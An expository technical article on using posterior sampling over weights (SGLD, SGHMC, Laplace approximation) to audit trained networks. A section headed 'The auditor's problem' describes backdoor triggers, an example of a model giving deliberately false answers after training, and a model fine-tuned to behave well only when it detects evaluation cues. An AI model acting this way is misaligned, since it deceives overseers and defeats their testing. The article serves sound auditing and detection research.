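# Posterior sampling over weights as a tool for auditing neural network behaviour

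## What is a posterior over weights, and what could an auditor learn from one?

Posterior sampling over weights is a way to study a trained neural network by drawing many slightly altered copies of it and recording how their errors vary. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which replaces a single best estimate with a probability distribution over all the values an unknown quantity might take. Statisticians mostly wanted such samples to measure how uncertain a network's predictions are. More recently, researchers have used them to ask which data an output depends on and whether the network produced that output in its usual way.

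A neural network is a function that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph or a passage of text into an output such as a label or the next word. A large network can have trillions of weights. K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Kimi. Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) defines the loss on an example with input x and correct answer y as −log p(y|x,w), where p(y|x,w) is the probability of the correct answer under the weights w. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training loss, L(w), is the average loss over the n training examples.

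The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. At every step, training computes the gradient on a minibatch (a small random batch of examples) and moves the weights a short way downhill. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and w* is the trained checkpoint under study. In practice, as Elliott and Murfet point out, w* is only the point where training stopped, though much of the theory assumes it is a minimum of the loss.

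### From one network to a distribution

Many other weight settings would have fitted the data about as well as w*, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them. It has two ingredients. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability of the whole training set D if the weights are w. The prior, φ(w), is a distribution over weights that the analyst fixes before looking at the data, commonly a Gaussian around zero. The posterior is their product, divided by a constant that makes the total probability one:

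p(w|D) = p(D|w) φ(w) / p(D)

Because the loss is a negative log-probability, multiplying the probabilities of all n correct answers gives exp(−nL(w)). The posterior is therefore high where the loss is low and the prior does not object. Most work on large networks adds one more factor, β, and drops the constant:

p(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβL(w))

β is called the inverse temperature, a name taken from physics, where the same formula describes how atoms distribute themselves over states of different energy. Setting β = 1 gives Bayes' posterior, and any other value gives a "tempered" one. Practitioners usually treat nβ as a single number, and a larger value concentrates the posterior more on weights with low loss. Suppose two weight settings are equally likely under the prior and their average losses differ by 0.001. With a million examples and β = 1, the better one is e^1000 times as probable, so a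 sampler will almost never visit the other. With nβ = 1,000, it is only 2.7 times as probable, and a sampler will visit both.

### Why auditors stay close to the trained weights

Sampling methods avoid computing the constant p(D), an integral over every possible weight setting that nobody can compute for a large network. They need only the relative probability of nearby settings, and the constant cancels. The harder problem is exploring the posterior, which *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) describes as highly multimodal, meaning that it has many separate regions of high probability. Some of these regions are copies of one another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 128 neurons has 128! equivalent orderings, a number with 216 digits. Such symmetries slow samplers down, as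 *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) notes in its review of the literature.

A serious attempt to sample from the posterior can take a lot of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler with strong theoretical guarantees that uses the whole training set at every step, on small image and text classifiers. A single sample could take the equivalent of tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

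Sommer and Rügamer think this picture is out of date. They say newer samplers need about as much compute as training did, once each run has a good starting point. But they also say that current uses typically involve millions of weights. The largest case in their survey is a language model in which the sampler varied 218 million weights, and K3 has about 13,000 times as many.

An auditor can sidestep most of this, because the object of interest is one particular network and not every network that might have come out of training. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, replace the broad prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights:

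p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here ‖w − w*‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, and γ, the localisation strength, sets the penalty for moving away from w*. In a direction where the loss does not change, the weights vary with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.1 when γ = 100. The resulting distribution is called the localised posterior. Nearly all auditing studies sample from it, usually with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small noisy gradient steps.

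This distribution is only loosely a posterior, because a prior should be set before seeing the data, and this one is centred on weights already trained on the data. Lau and colleagues present the prior as a practical substitute for confining the sampler to a small ball around w*. It is best read as a rule for how strongly to perturb the network and in which directions, rather than as a degree of belief about the right weights. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, observe that β and γ are part of the definition of the localised posterior, and that no rigorous rule exists for choosing them. Two auditors who pick different values are therefore measuring different distributions, even if both sample perfectly.

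### Curvature and flat directions

The samples depend on the shape of the loss around w*, which is usually described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss climbs steeply both ways along its direction, zero means the loss is flat to second order, and a negative one means it curves downwards.

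Two toy losses with two weights each show why the Hessian may not be enough. The loss w1² + w2² is a round bowl. Its curvature at the bottom is 2 in every direction, and exp(−nβL) is exactly a Gaussian. The loss w1²w2² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross along the two axes. At the centre of the cross every second derivative is zero, but the loss still rises along the diagonal, where w1 = w2 = t gives t⁴. A Gaussian built from the Hessian at that point would be infinitely wide in all directions. A minimum like this, with zero curvature in some directions, is called degenerate, and no Gaussian fully describes its surroundings.

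The bowl and the cross differ in how much area has nearly minimal loss. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region with loss below 0.01 has an area of 0.03 for the bowl and 1.3 for the cross. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 shrinks the bowl's area a hundredfold but the cross's only about sixfold. Lau and colleagues call the exponent that sets how fast the area shrinks the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the cross, whose area also has a logarithmic factor.

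Real networks look much more like the cross. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, examined an image classifier with 410,880 weights and found about 900 directions of high curvature, with almost all the others nearly flat. They attribute the flatness to symmetries. For example, doubling the weights going into one of the network's neurons and halving the weights coming out leaves the function the same. Other changes, which would not affect the function of a purely linear network, alter this one's only slightly. For language models, *HessFormer* (2025) found eigenvalues clustered around zero but could not determine whether those directions are exactly flat or just very close to it. The distinction often matters little for a sampler, because the Gaussian prior sets the spread in either case when the curvature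 times nβ is far below γ.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) argue in *From Global to Local* that people too often picture a neural network's posterior as a set of isolated Gaussian humps, and that because this picture is misleading, sampling even one small neighbourhood is hard. A further complication in large models is that the trained weights w* may not be at a minimum of the loss. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the loss curvatures of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found some very large negative ones. Because OpenAI's training data is not public, the measurement used a public text collection, so it is weak evidence about the loss that training minimised. If that loss also has a direction with negative curvature −h at w*, the localised posterior peaks at w* along that direction only if γ is larger than nβh. With a smaller γ, the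 samples drift downhill and describe a nearby network that fits better.

### The auditor's problem

A network can give a correct or harmless answer through a process that nobody intended. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model usually predicts that the cameras will keep showing the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. But it might make the same prediction because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposes checking whether each new output arises for the normal reason, meaning the one that accounts for the same behaviour on cases people already trust.

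A more everyday version is the backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that may label a picture "airplane" because of the aircraft's features or because of a checkerboard pattern that acts as a trigger. Someone who knows the true label can check whether the answer is right, but that check doesn't show which of the two caused it. In the paper's setting, the auditor has the trained weights and a trusted set (examples on which the network is believed to work normally), but knows nothing about how the training went.

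Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows formally why more testing is not enough to verify a model whose behaviour can depend on cues that it is being tested. Under stated assumptions, a finite set of tests can narrow the candidates only to a class of models that behave alike during testing and may differ everywhere else. To show that such models exist, he fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied fully when its prompts carried explicit signs of an evaluation and behaved differently when those signs were missing. The theorem is close to common sense, since tests cannot cover inputs that nobody tried, and the fine-tuned model shows that the problem can occur but not how often it arises by itself. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification needs some information from inside the model, not that tests are useless.

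*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) accepts that systems can reach the same scores by different strategies, but recommends telling those strategies apart with better behavioural tests. It regards findings about internal mechanisms as a useful complement, though hard to translate into general descriptions of behaviour. Access to the weights does not directly solve the problem either. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) quotes a warning from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe that in networks of this kind the role of a weight is not uniquely determined, so an inspector cannot read the designer's intention off the weight values.

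### What shaking the weights adds

Posterior samples provide evidence that neither test scores nor a list of weights provides. As Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe the intuition, inputs that use the same mechanisms inside the network should have losses that change together when the weights change.

A made-up classifier with three weights, b, w1 and w2, scores a picture for "airplane" as b + w1 if it has wings and b + w2 if it has a checkerboard. When w1 = w2, a winged picture and a checkerboard picture get identical scores, so comparing those scores can't reveal that they depend on different weights. If the three weights vary independently with equal variance, the scores of two winged pictures have a correlation of 1, because both are b + w1. The scores of a winged picture and a checkerboard picture have a correlation of 1/2, because they share only b. An auditor can therefore detect the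 difference in mechanism by computing these correlations.

An observable is any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on one example, the average loss on a test set, or the score of a particular answer. A coupling score is the covariance or correlation between an observable and the loss on some data, taken across the sampled weights. Elliott and Murfet use a standard model from physics to show how much such covariances can recover. The model is a 20-by-20 grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. They put a wall with a one-site gap down the middle and measured how strongly a single magnet on the left varied with the total for each half. At a moderate temperature, the covariance with its own half was more than 25 times the covariance with the other half, so the wall could be detected from the fluctuations alone. Near the critical temperature, where correlations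 stretch across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1 and the wall became almost undetectable. An auditor who chooses a poor value of nβ could miss real structure in the same way.

Two behaviours can also depend on the same weights but occur for different reasons. ARC's essay discusses a model that predicts honestly during training and later gives deliberately false answers, and supposes that both behaviours involve the same parts of the model. ARC hopes that a good detector could still separate them, but a score that responds mainly to shared weights might not.

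A coupling score can mislead an auditor in three ways, and each takes different evidence to rule out. The samples may be wrong because the sampler never reached the distribution in the formula. The samples may be right, but the score may not track what the auditor cares about, such as the effect of removing some training data or the presence of a backdoor. Or the score may look meaningful in one run but change with a different random seed, a different γ or a slightly later checkpoint. A score that passes one of these checks can still fail another, since a sampler with a constant bias can return the same wrong number every time.

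## How does stochastic-gradient MCMC sample the weights around a trained network?

SGLD has a constant bias of this kind, and the size of the bias depends on settings the auditor picks. SGLD is a form of stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A Markov chain is a sequence in which each state depends only on the previous state and on chance. MCMC methods build a chain that visits each region, over a long run, in proportion to its probability under a target distribution, which here is the localised posterior. "Stochastic gradient" means that each step uses a gradient from a minibatch instead of the whole training set.

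### From a diffusion to the posterior

The method copies the motion of a particle that slides downhill while random kicks push it about. For a target density p(w), this Langevin diffusion follows the equation

dw = ½∇log p(w) dt + dB

Here ∇log p(w) is the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. The term dB stands for the kicks, which over a time t add up to Gaussian noise with variance t on every weight. For the localised posterior,

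∇log p(w) = −nβ∇L(w) − γ(w − w*)

so the particle moves towards lower loss and also back towards the trained weights.

The particle's long-run distribution can be understood through a large cloud of such particles with density ρ(w). The drift moves them toward higher probability, a flow of ½ρ∇log p. The kicks spread them from denser regions to sparser ones, a flow of −½∇ρ. If ρ equals p, the first flow is ½∇p, since p∇log p = ∇p, and the second is −½∇p. The flows cancel everywhere, so the cloud's density stays constant and p is the stationary distribution. Under suitable conditions on p, the cloud also approaches p from any starting point.

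A computer has to replace the continuous motion with steps of some size ε:

w_{t+1} = w_t + (ε/2)∇log p(w_t) + √ε η_t

where η_t holds a fresh standard Gaussian number for every weight. The square root appears because kicks over a time ε have variance ε. Each such step still needs the gradient on all n training examples.

In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011), Welling and Teh replaced the full gradient with a minibatch estimate, which is right on average but adds noise. They argued that this noise can be ignored when the step size ε is small, because its variance per step is proportional to ε², while the variance of the noise added deliberately is proportional to ε. They shrank ε towards zero during the run, slowly enough that the chain could still travel any distance. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) proved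 that averages over such a chain converge to the posterior averages. But the chain slows as ε shrinks, so most users now keep ε fixed and accept some bias.

With the localising prior, the update that Lau and colleagues use is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε η_t

where L_B is the average loss on the minibatch B. Without the noise and the γ term, this is ordinary training with a learning rate of εnβ/2. The whole procedure is short:

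```
w ← w*
for t = 1 to T:
    draw a minibatch B of m training examples
    g ← gradient of the average loss on B, at w
    η ← one standard Gaussian number per weight
    w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ·g + γ·(w − w*)] + √ε·η
    if t > burn-in:
        record the losses and other observables at w
```

A coupling score requires the losses on the same fixed examples at every draw, so the last line takes extra passes through the network. Computing these losses during sampling also removes the need to store the sampled weights.

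### A one-dimensional example

With a single weight, all the errors have exact formulas. If w* is zero and the loss has curvature h there, the localised posterior is a Gaussian with total curvature a = nβh + γ and variance 1/a. For example, nβ = 1,000, h = 0.099 and γ = 1 give a = 100 and a variance of 0.01.

With the exact gradient, one step of the chain is

w_{t+1} = (1 − εa/2)w_t + √ε η_t

Once the chain has settled, its variance V must be the same before and after a step, so V = (1 − εa/2)²V + ε. Solving for V gives

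V = 1 / (a(1 − εa/4))

At ε = 0.01, the chain has a variance of 0.0133, a third more than the correct 0.01. At ε = 0.001, its variance is 2.6% too high. When εa is between 2 and 4, every step overshoots the minimum, but the chain still settles. When εa is 4 or more, the overshoot no longer shrinks and the chain diverges.

Now let the minibatch estimate of ∇log p have variance s². Each step multiplies it by ε/2, which adds ε²s²/4 to the variance, and the result is

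V = (1 + εs²/4) / (a(1 − εa/4))

With s² = 100 and ε = 0.01, the variance rises by another quarter, to 0.0167.

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analyse the same model and point out that the chain's mean is exactly right at any stable step size, and only its spread is wrong. This is a problem for auditing because coupling scores are covariances. Correlations would be unaffected if the spread were inflated equally in every direction, but the inflation varies because directions differ in curvature and gradient noise.

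How large is s² in practice? If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², then s² = (nβ)²σ²/m for a minibatch of m examples. Welling and Teh use a standard result for models whose predicted probabilities are accurate, namely that σ² is about equal to the curvature h. Putting this into the formula gives

εs²/4 ≈ (εa/4) × (nβ/m)

so the minibatch error is about nβ/m times the discretisation error. In the example with ε = 0.001 and m = 100, discretisation widens the distribution by 2.6% and minibatch noise by about 25%. An auditor who raises nβ for a sharper posterior should therefore expect to need smaller steps or larger batches. The approximation is too pessimistic for data that the network fits almost perfectly, because there the single-example gradients nearly vanish.

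### Why nobody corrects the steps

Classical MCMC has a remedy for discretisation error. It treats each step from w to w′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(w′)q(w|w′) / (p(w)q(w′|w)))

where q(w′|w) is the chance density of proposing w′ from w. After a rejection the chain stays where it was for one more draw. With full gradients, this makes p exactly stationary at any step size.

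The acceptance check uses the ratio p(w′)/p(w), which depends on the loss over the entire training set, so it would require a pass through all the data at every step. Estimating the ratio from a minibatch doesn't work well either, because the logarithm of the ratio contains the difference in loss multiplied by nβ. If nβ is 72,000, an error of 0.0001 in that difference changes the ratio by a factor of more than 1,000. Lau and colleagues therefore compute the acceptance probability on a small fraction of the steps and use it only as a diagnostic. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average is a sign of numerical error, which a smaller ε reduces.

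Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the effect of this omission. They ran SGLD and its full-gradient, accept-reject counterpart on small networks with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, using between 100 and 100,000 training examples. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates of the local learning coefficient, and SGLD needed far less compute on the larger datasets. The estimate depends on how far the average sampled loss lies above the loss at w*, so an inflated spread would affect it. But the test was easier for SGLD than real data would be, because the network itself generated the training labels without noise, which made the gradient on each example zero at w*.

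For general smooth targets, Vollmer and colleagues show that the long-run average of an observable is off by an amount proportional to ε, plus smaller terms. The gradient noise adds its own part to this leading error. For a run of K steps, they bound the mean squared error by a constant times

ε² + 1/(Kε)

The first term is bias and the second is sampling noise, so a longer run at the same ε reduces only the second. The best ε is proportional to K^(−1/3). The typical error then also falls as K^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for an unbiased sampler. They also propose a correction that reduces the injected noise to compensate for the minibatch noise. This removes the minibatch bias to first order, but it requires an estimate of the gradient's covariance, and the uncorrected method did better at larger step sizes in their Gaussian example.

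The newest bounds depend on how extreme the gradient noise can be, as well as on its variance. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, bound the distance between the chain's long-run distribution and the target for losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the step size if the noise has a finite fourth moment, which limits how extreme its rare values can be. If only the variance is known to be finite, the bound is weaker and proportional to the square root of the step size. An example in which noise of fixed variance arrives in ever rarer and larger spikes shows that no better general bound is possible in this case. A training set with a few examples of very large gradient could produce such noise.

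Neural networks break the assumptions behind all these results. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network, a stack of N layers with no nonlinear functions between them, is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. For N above 1, its gradient grows faster than the theorems allow, and the chain can diverge even at a small step size. For example, if the target is proportional to exp(−w⁴), the drift part of a step multiplies w by 1 − 2εw². With ε = 0.01, a chain that gets beyond |w| = 10 moves further out at every step, going from 11 to about −16 and then to about 61. But nearly all of this target's probability lies within 2 of zero, so a short chain that starts at the centre will practically never get that far. This may be part of why local sampling works better than the theory suggests, although Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the question as open.

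### What each setting does

Besides nβ and γ, the auditor chooses four settings that affect only how well the chain samples the distribution.

| Setting | Role | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | Distance moved per step | Chain stays too close to w* | Inflated spread, then divergence |
| nβ | Strength of the loss against the prior and the noise | Samples perform much worse than the trained network | Very narrow distribution that needs tiny steps |
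| Localisation γ | Pull back towards w* | Chain drifts off to a different network | Samples reflect the prior and not the loss |
| Batch size m | Accuracy of each gradient | Extra variance | Higher cost per step |
| Burn-in | Early draws to discard | Draws near w* distort the averages | Wasted computation |
| Number of chains | Independent repeats | Noisy scores and no cross-check | Higher total cost |

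Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments on deep linear networks give an idea of typical values. They used n = 1,000,000 training examples and β = 1/log n, which comes from the theory of the local learning coefficient and makes nβ about 72,000. They set γ to 1 and the batch size to 500. For each estimate, they ran a single chain of 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%.

Lau and colleagues found step size to be the most important setting, and a value chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another. In their deep linear networks, they reduced the step size ε from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for about a thousand weights to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for about 100 million. With nβ at 72,000, the smaller value corresponds to a learning rate of roughly 0.0007.

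With steps this small, the length of the run determines how far the chain spreads in flat directions, and γ has little influence. In a direction where the loss is perfectly flat, the localised posterior with γ = 1 has a standard deviation of 1. A chain that starts at w* and takes 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ reaches a variance of only 0.001 in that direction, a standard deviation of about 0.03. By then the pull towards w* has had almost no effect. The narrower spread doesn't affect a score built from losses if the loss stays flat however far the chain moves in that direction. It does affect the score if moving along a flat direction changes the curvature in other directions, as it does along the arms of the cross-shaped minimum of w1²w2².

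Burn-in is unusual in this setting because the chain starts at one of the best points in its neighbourhood, so the loss rises at first. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) describes this pattern in networks that classify sleep stages. The chains moved away from the trained solution and then levelled off at a higher loss, with occasional spikes. Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient as nβ times the average rise in loss above the loss at w*, so draws taken while the loss is still rising lower the estimate. They advise waiting until the loss trace is flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

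Larger batches reduce the noise but require more computation. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, worked out when minibatches need less computation than full gradients for well-behaved targets. Full gradients can need less only if the dataset has fewer than about 1/δ examples, where δ is the desired accuracy. Ignoring constants, that is roughly a hundred examples for an accuracy of 0.01, so minibatches need less computation for any modern training set. They also found that the amount of computation depends heavily on batch size, contrary to an earlier analysis.

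Averaging over several chains reduces sampling noise, and disagreement between them is a sign that sampling has gone wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of mixing when every chain starts at the same w*, because the chains may all have stayed near it. Separate tests are needed to check whether chains mix in real networks.

### Momentum, preconditioning and adaptive steps

Plain SGLD uses the same step size ε for every weight. The steepest direction limits ε, which must stay below 4 divided by the largest total curvature. In the flattest direction, the chain needs about 2/(εγ) steps to lose most of its dependence on the starting point. If the largest curvature is 10,000 and γ is 1, then ε must be under 0.0004 and the wait is at least 5,000 steps. Most variants of SGLD are attempts to narrow the gap between the step size that steep directions allow and the larger one that flat directions need.

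Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the chain momentum, so that it keeps moving in a consistent direction instead of wandering. It stores a velocity v for each weight and repeats two updates:

v ← (1 − α)v + (ε/2)∇log p̂(w) + √(αε) η

w ← w + v

where ∇log p̂ is the minibatch estimate and α is a friction that drains the energy the noise puts in. The constants have to match. Hitchcock and Hoogland's published pseudocode has √(2αε) as the noise term next to the same gradient term, which for small steps would double the variance in the one-dimensional example. Papers also differ on whether the "step size" means ε or ε/2, so settings copied from one to another can be off by a factor of two.

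Too little friction lets minibatch noise heat the chain. *Improving the stability of the covariance-controlled adaptive Langevin thermostat* (2025) compared samplers on telling handwritten sevens from nines, where always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. At low friction, SGHMC had a loss of 0.42 with the smallest step size, 3.4 at about four times that step, and infinity at ten times. The stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT), which adjusts its friction during the run to absorb gradient noise of unknown size, stayed between 0.24 and 0.29. The paper's own variant stayed below 0.18.

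Preconditioning rescales the steps separately for each weight. The RMSProp version, borrowed from a training method, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides ε by its square root, so that weights with large gradients take short steps. The rescaled ε multiplies the drift, and its square root multiplies the noise. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's comparison of five samplers, this version and a similar one based on the Adam optimiser gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than the others. The RMSProp version also fails visibly when ε is too large, whereas plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning, which makes it less suitable for auditing. However, the RMSProp version consistently overestimated the local learning coefficient at less degenerate minima.

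Rescaling the steps can also bias the samples. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang, 2025) explains that if the rescaling varies across weight space, the drift needs an extra correction term, which practical versions omit because it takes a lot of computation. Without it, the chain spends too long where its steps are short. In one dimension, it samples the posterior divided by the local step scale. The error is small if the scale barely changes over the sampled region, which is more plausible for a small neighbourhood of w* than for a whole posterior.

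Rajpal and colleagues avoid the correction by adapting a single step size shared by all the weights. Their method shortens the step when recent gradients have been large, then weights each draw by its step size to undo the bias. On handwritten digits, it reduced the test loss from 0.086 to 0.080 under a prior that pushes most weights towards zero, but made no real difference under a Gaussian prior. The localised posterior has a Gaussian prior, so an auditor may gain little accuracy from the method. Its stability is more relevant, since it kept working at step sizes where plain SGLD diverged.

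*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) reports something similar for a sampler that moves at constant speed and adapts its step size. It compares this sampler with SGHMC on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. At a well-chosen step size, SGHMC did slightly better, with 4.72 against 4.78. At ten times that step size, SGHMC's perplexity rose to 22.0 and the adaptive sampler's to 5.7. Adapting the step size seems to protect against a bad setting more than it improves samples at a good one.

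Cyclical step sizes suit exploring the whole posterior rather than auditing a single checkpoint. The step size follows a repeating cosine curve, with long steps to reach new regions of high probability and short ones to sample each region in detail.

### Sampling only some of the weights

An auditor can also hold most of the network fixed and sample a single component. The update stays the same, except that gradients and noise apply only to the chosen weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland did this with individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. Each head in their small four-layer model had about 33,000 weights. Tracking one head's local learning coefficient throughout training took about 15 minutes on one Google TPU chip.

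*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) formally defines restricted sampling, which confines the posterior to a slice of weight space. The weights outside the slice stay fixed, whereas the full sampler lets them move even if only the chosen weights are examined. Suppose two weights each have a total curvature of 100 and a cross-term of 99. With the second weight frozen, the first has a variance of 0.01. When both can move, its variance is 0.50, because a change in the second can almost cancel a change in the first. Restricted sampling therefore measures what happens when one component changes and the rest of the network cannot adjust, and it can miss a dependence that runs through several components at once.

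## What does the Laplace approximation put in place of sampling?

The Laplace approximation replaces the localised posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*, and takes its width in each direction from the curvature of the loss at w*. Because this shape is assumed, the auditor doesn't need a chain to explore it and can draw weights directly. Every draw is independent, and there is no step size, burn-in or mixing to check. The drawback is that the whole distribution is based on the loss at a single point.

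### Deriving the Gaussian

Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the localised posterior is

U(w) = nβL(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²

Let δ = w − w* be the change in the weights, g the gradient of L at w*, and H the Hessian there. A second-order expansion gives

U(w* + δ) ≈ nβL(w*) + nβgᵀδ + ½δᵀ(nβH + γI)δ

where I is the identity matrix. If w* is a minimum, g is zero and the middle term vanishes. The rest is quadratic in δ, so exp(−U) is a Gaussian:

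w ~ N(w*, Σ), with Σ = (nβH + γI)⁻¹

In a direction with curvature h, the variance is 1/(nβh + γ), the value that SGLD only approached as its step size shrank.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the Gaussian exists only if the matrix inside the inverse is positive-definite, so the curvature in every direction must be above −γ/nβ. *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (2022) shows that if training stopped before the gradient g reached zero, the centre of the Gaussian moves from w* to w* − nβΣg in this notation. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a gradient of 0.001 in a direction with no curvature moves the centre by 1, which is one standard deviation.

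Coupling scores need no draws at all if the losses are nearly linear over the width of the Gaussian. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the covariance between the losses on examples z and z′ as

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′)

which has the same form as a classical influence function.

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss, whereas *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) uses the loss summed over examples. It also writes γ² for the variance of the prior, so its γ² is 1/γ here. Its formula for the Hessian has a minus sign in front of the prior term that should be a plus.

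### The problem of size

The Laplace approximation dates back to Pierre-Simon Laplace's work in the 1770s, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. According to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022), it fell out of favour as networks grew and the Hessian required too much computation. Ritter, Botev and Barber revived it in 2018 by using a compressed form of the curvature. Daxberger and colleagues later released a software library covering the main variants, and found that their default version added almost no computational overhead to ordinary training and prediction.

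Σ has a row and a column for every weight, so the number of entries is the square of the number of weights. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) could form and invert the full matrix for an image classifier with 11,878 weights (141 million entries), but not for one with 672,890 weights, where the matrix would have 453 billion entries and take up about 1.8 terabytes at four bytes each. Every practical version for a larger network therefore discards some of the curvature information.

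### Substitutes for the Hessian

Most versions also replace the Hessian itself. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the loss on one example is

JᵀΛJ + Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c) ∇²f_c

where f_c is the network's raw output for class c, J holds the derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights, and Λ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second, which contains the curvature of the network's own function. For the usual losses, the first term has no negative eigenvalues, so the Gaussian exists for any positive γ. The dropped term is small on examples that the network predicts well, because ∂ℓ/∂f_c is then close to zero.

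This is convenient, but it can hide the fact that w* is not a minimum. The true Hessian would reveal this through large negative eigenvalues, which the measurements on OpenAI's open-weight model suggest can occur. The Gauss-Newton matrix gives a well-behaved Gaussian around w* whether or not w* is a minimum.

The Fisher information matrix averages the outer product of the loss gradient with itself over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Daxberger and colleagues treat it as interchangeable with the Gauss-Newton matrix, since the two are equal for common losses. The "empirical Fisher" uses the training labels instead, which can give a different result. If a yes-or-no classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the curvature of its loss with respect to its output is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The Fisher gives the same number, 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, but the empirical Fisher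 gives 0.1² = 0.01, which is nine times too small.

### Storing less of the curvature

Except in the last row, the memory figures below are for a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs (a million weights).

| Form | What it discards | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Full block for the layer | Links with other layers | 1 trillion |
| Kronecker-factored (K-FAC) | Also the link between a layer's inputs and its output gradients | 2 million |
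| Diagonal | All links between weights | 1 million |
| Low-rank, 100 directions | Curvature in every other direction | 100 million |
| Last layer only | All variation in earlier layers | The square of the number of last-layer weights, or less if factored |

The diagonal form is least accurate for correlated weights because it gives each weight the variance it would have if all the others were fixed. In the earlier two-weight example, that variance is 0.01 instead of 0.50. Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal versions predict significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones and advise against them.

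A layer's gradient on one example is the product of an input vector a and an output-gradient vector b. The exact curvature averages products of these gradients over the examples. K-FAC instead averages the inputs and the output gradients separately and multiplies the two averages, which *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) points out is exact only for a single example. Suppose an input is active on half the examples, with a² = 4, and the network is already certain of its answers there, so b² = 0. On the other half, a² = 0 and b² = 4. The true average of a²b² is 0, but a² and b² each average 2, so K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4. The resulting Gaussian would give the weight very little variance even though the data do not constrain it.

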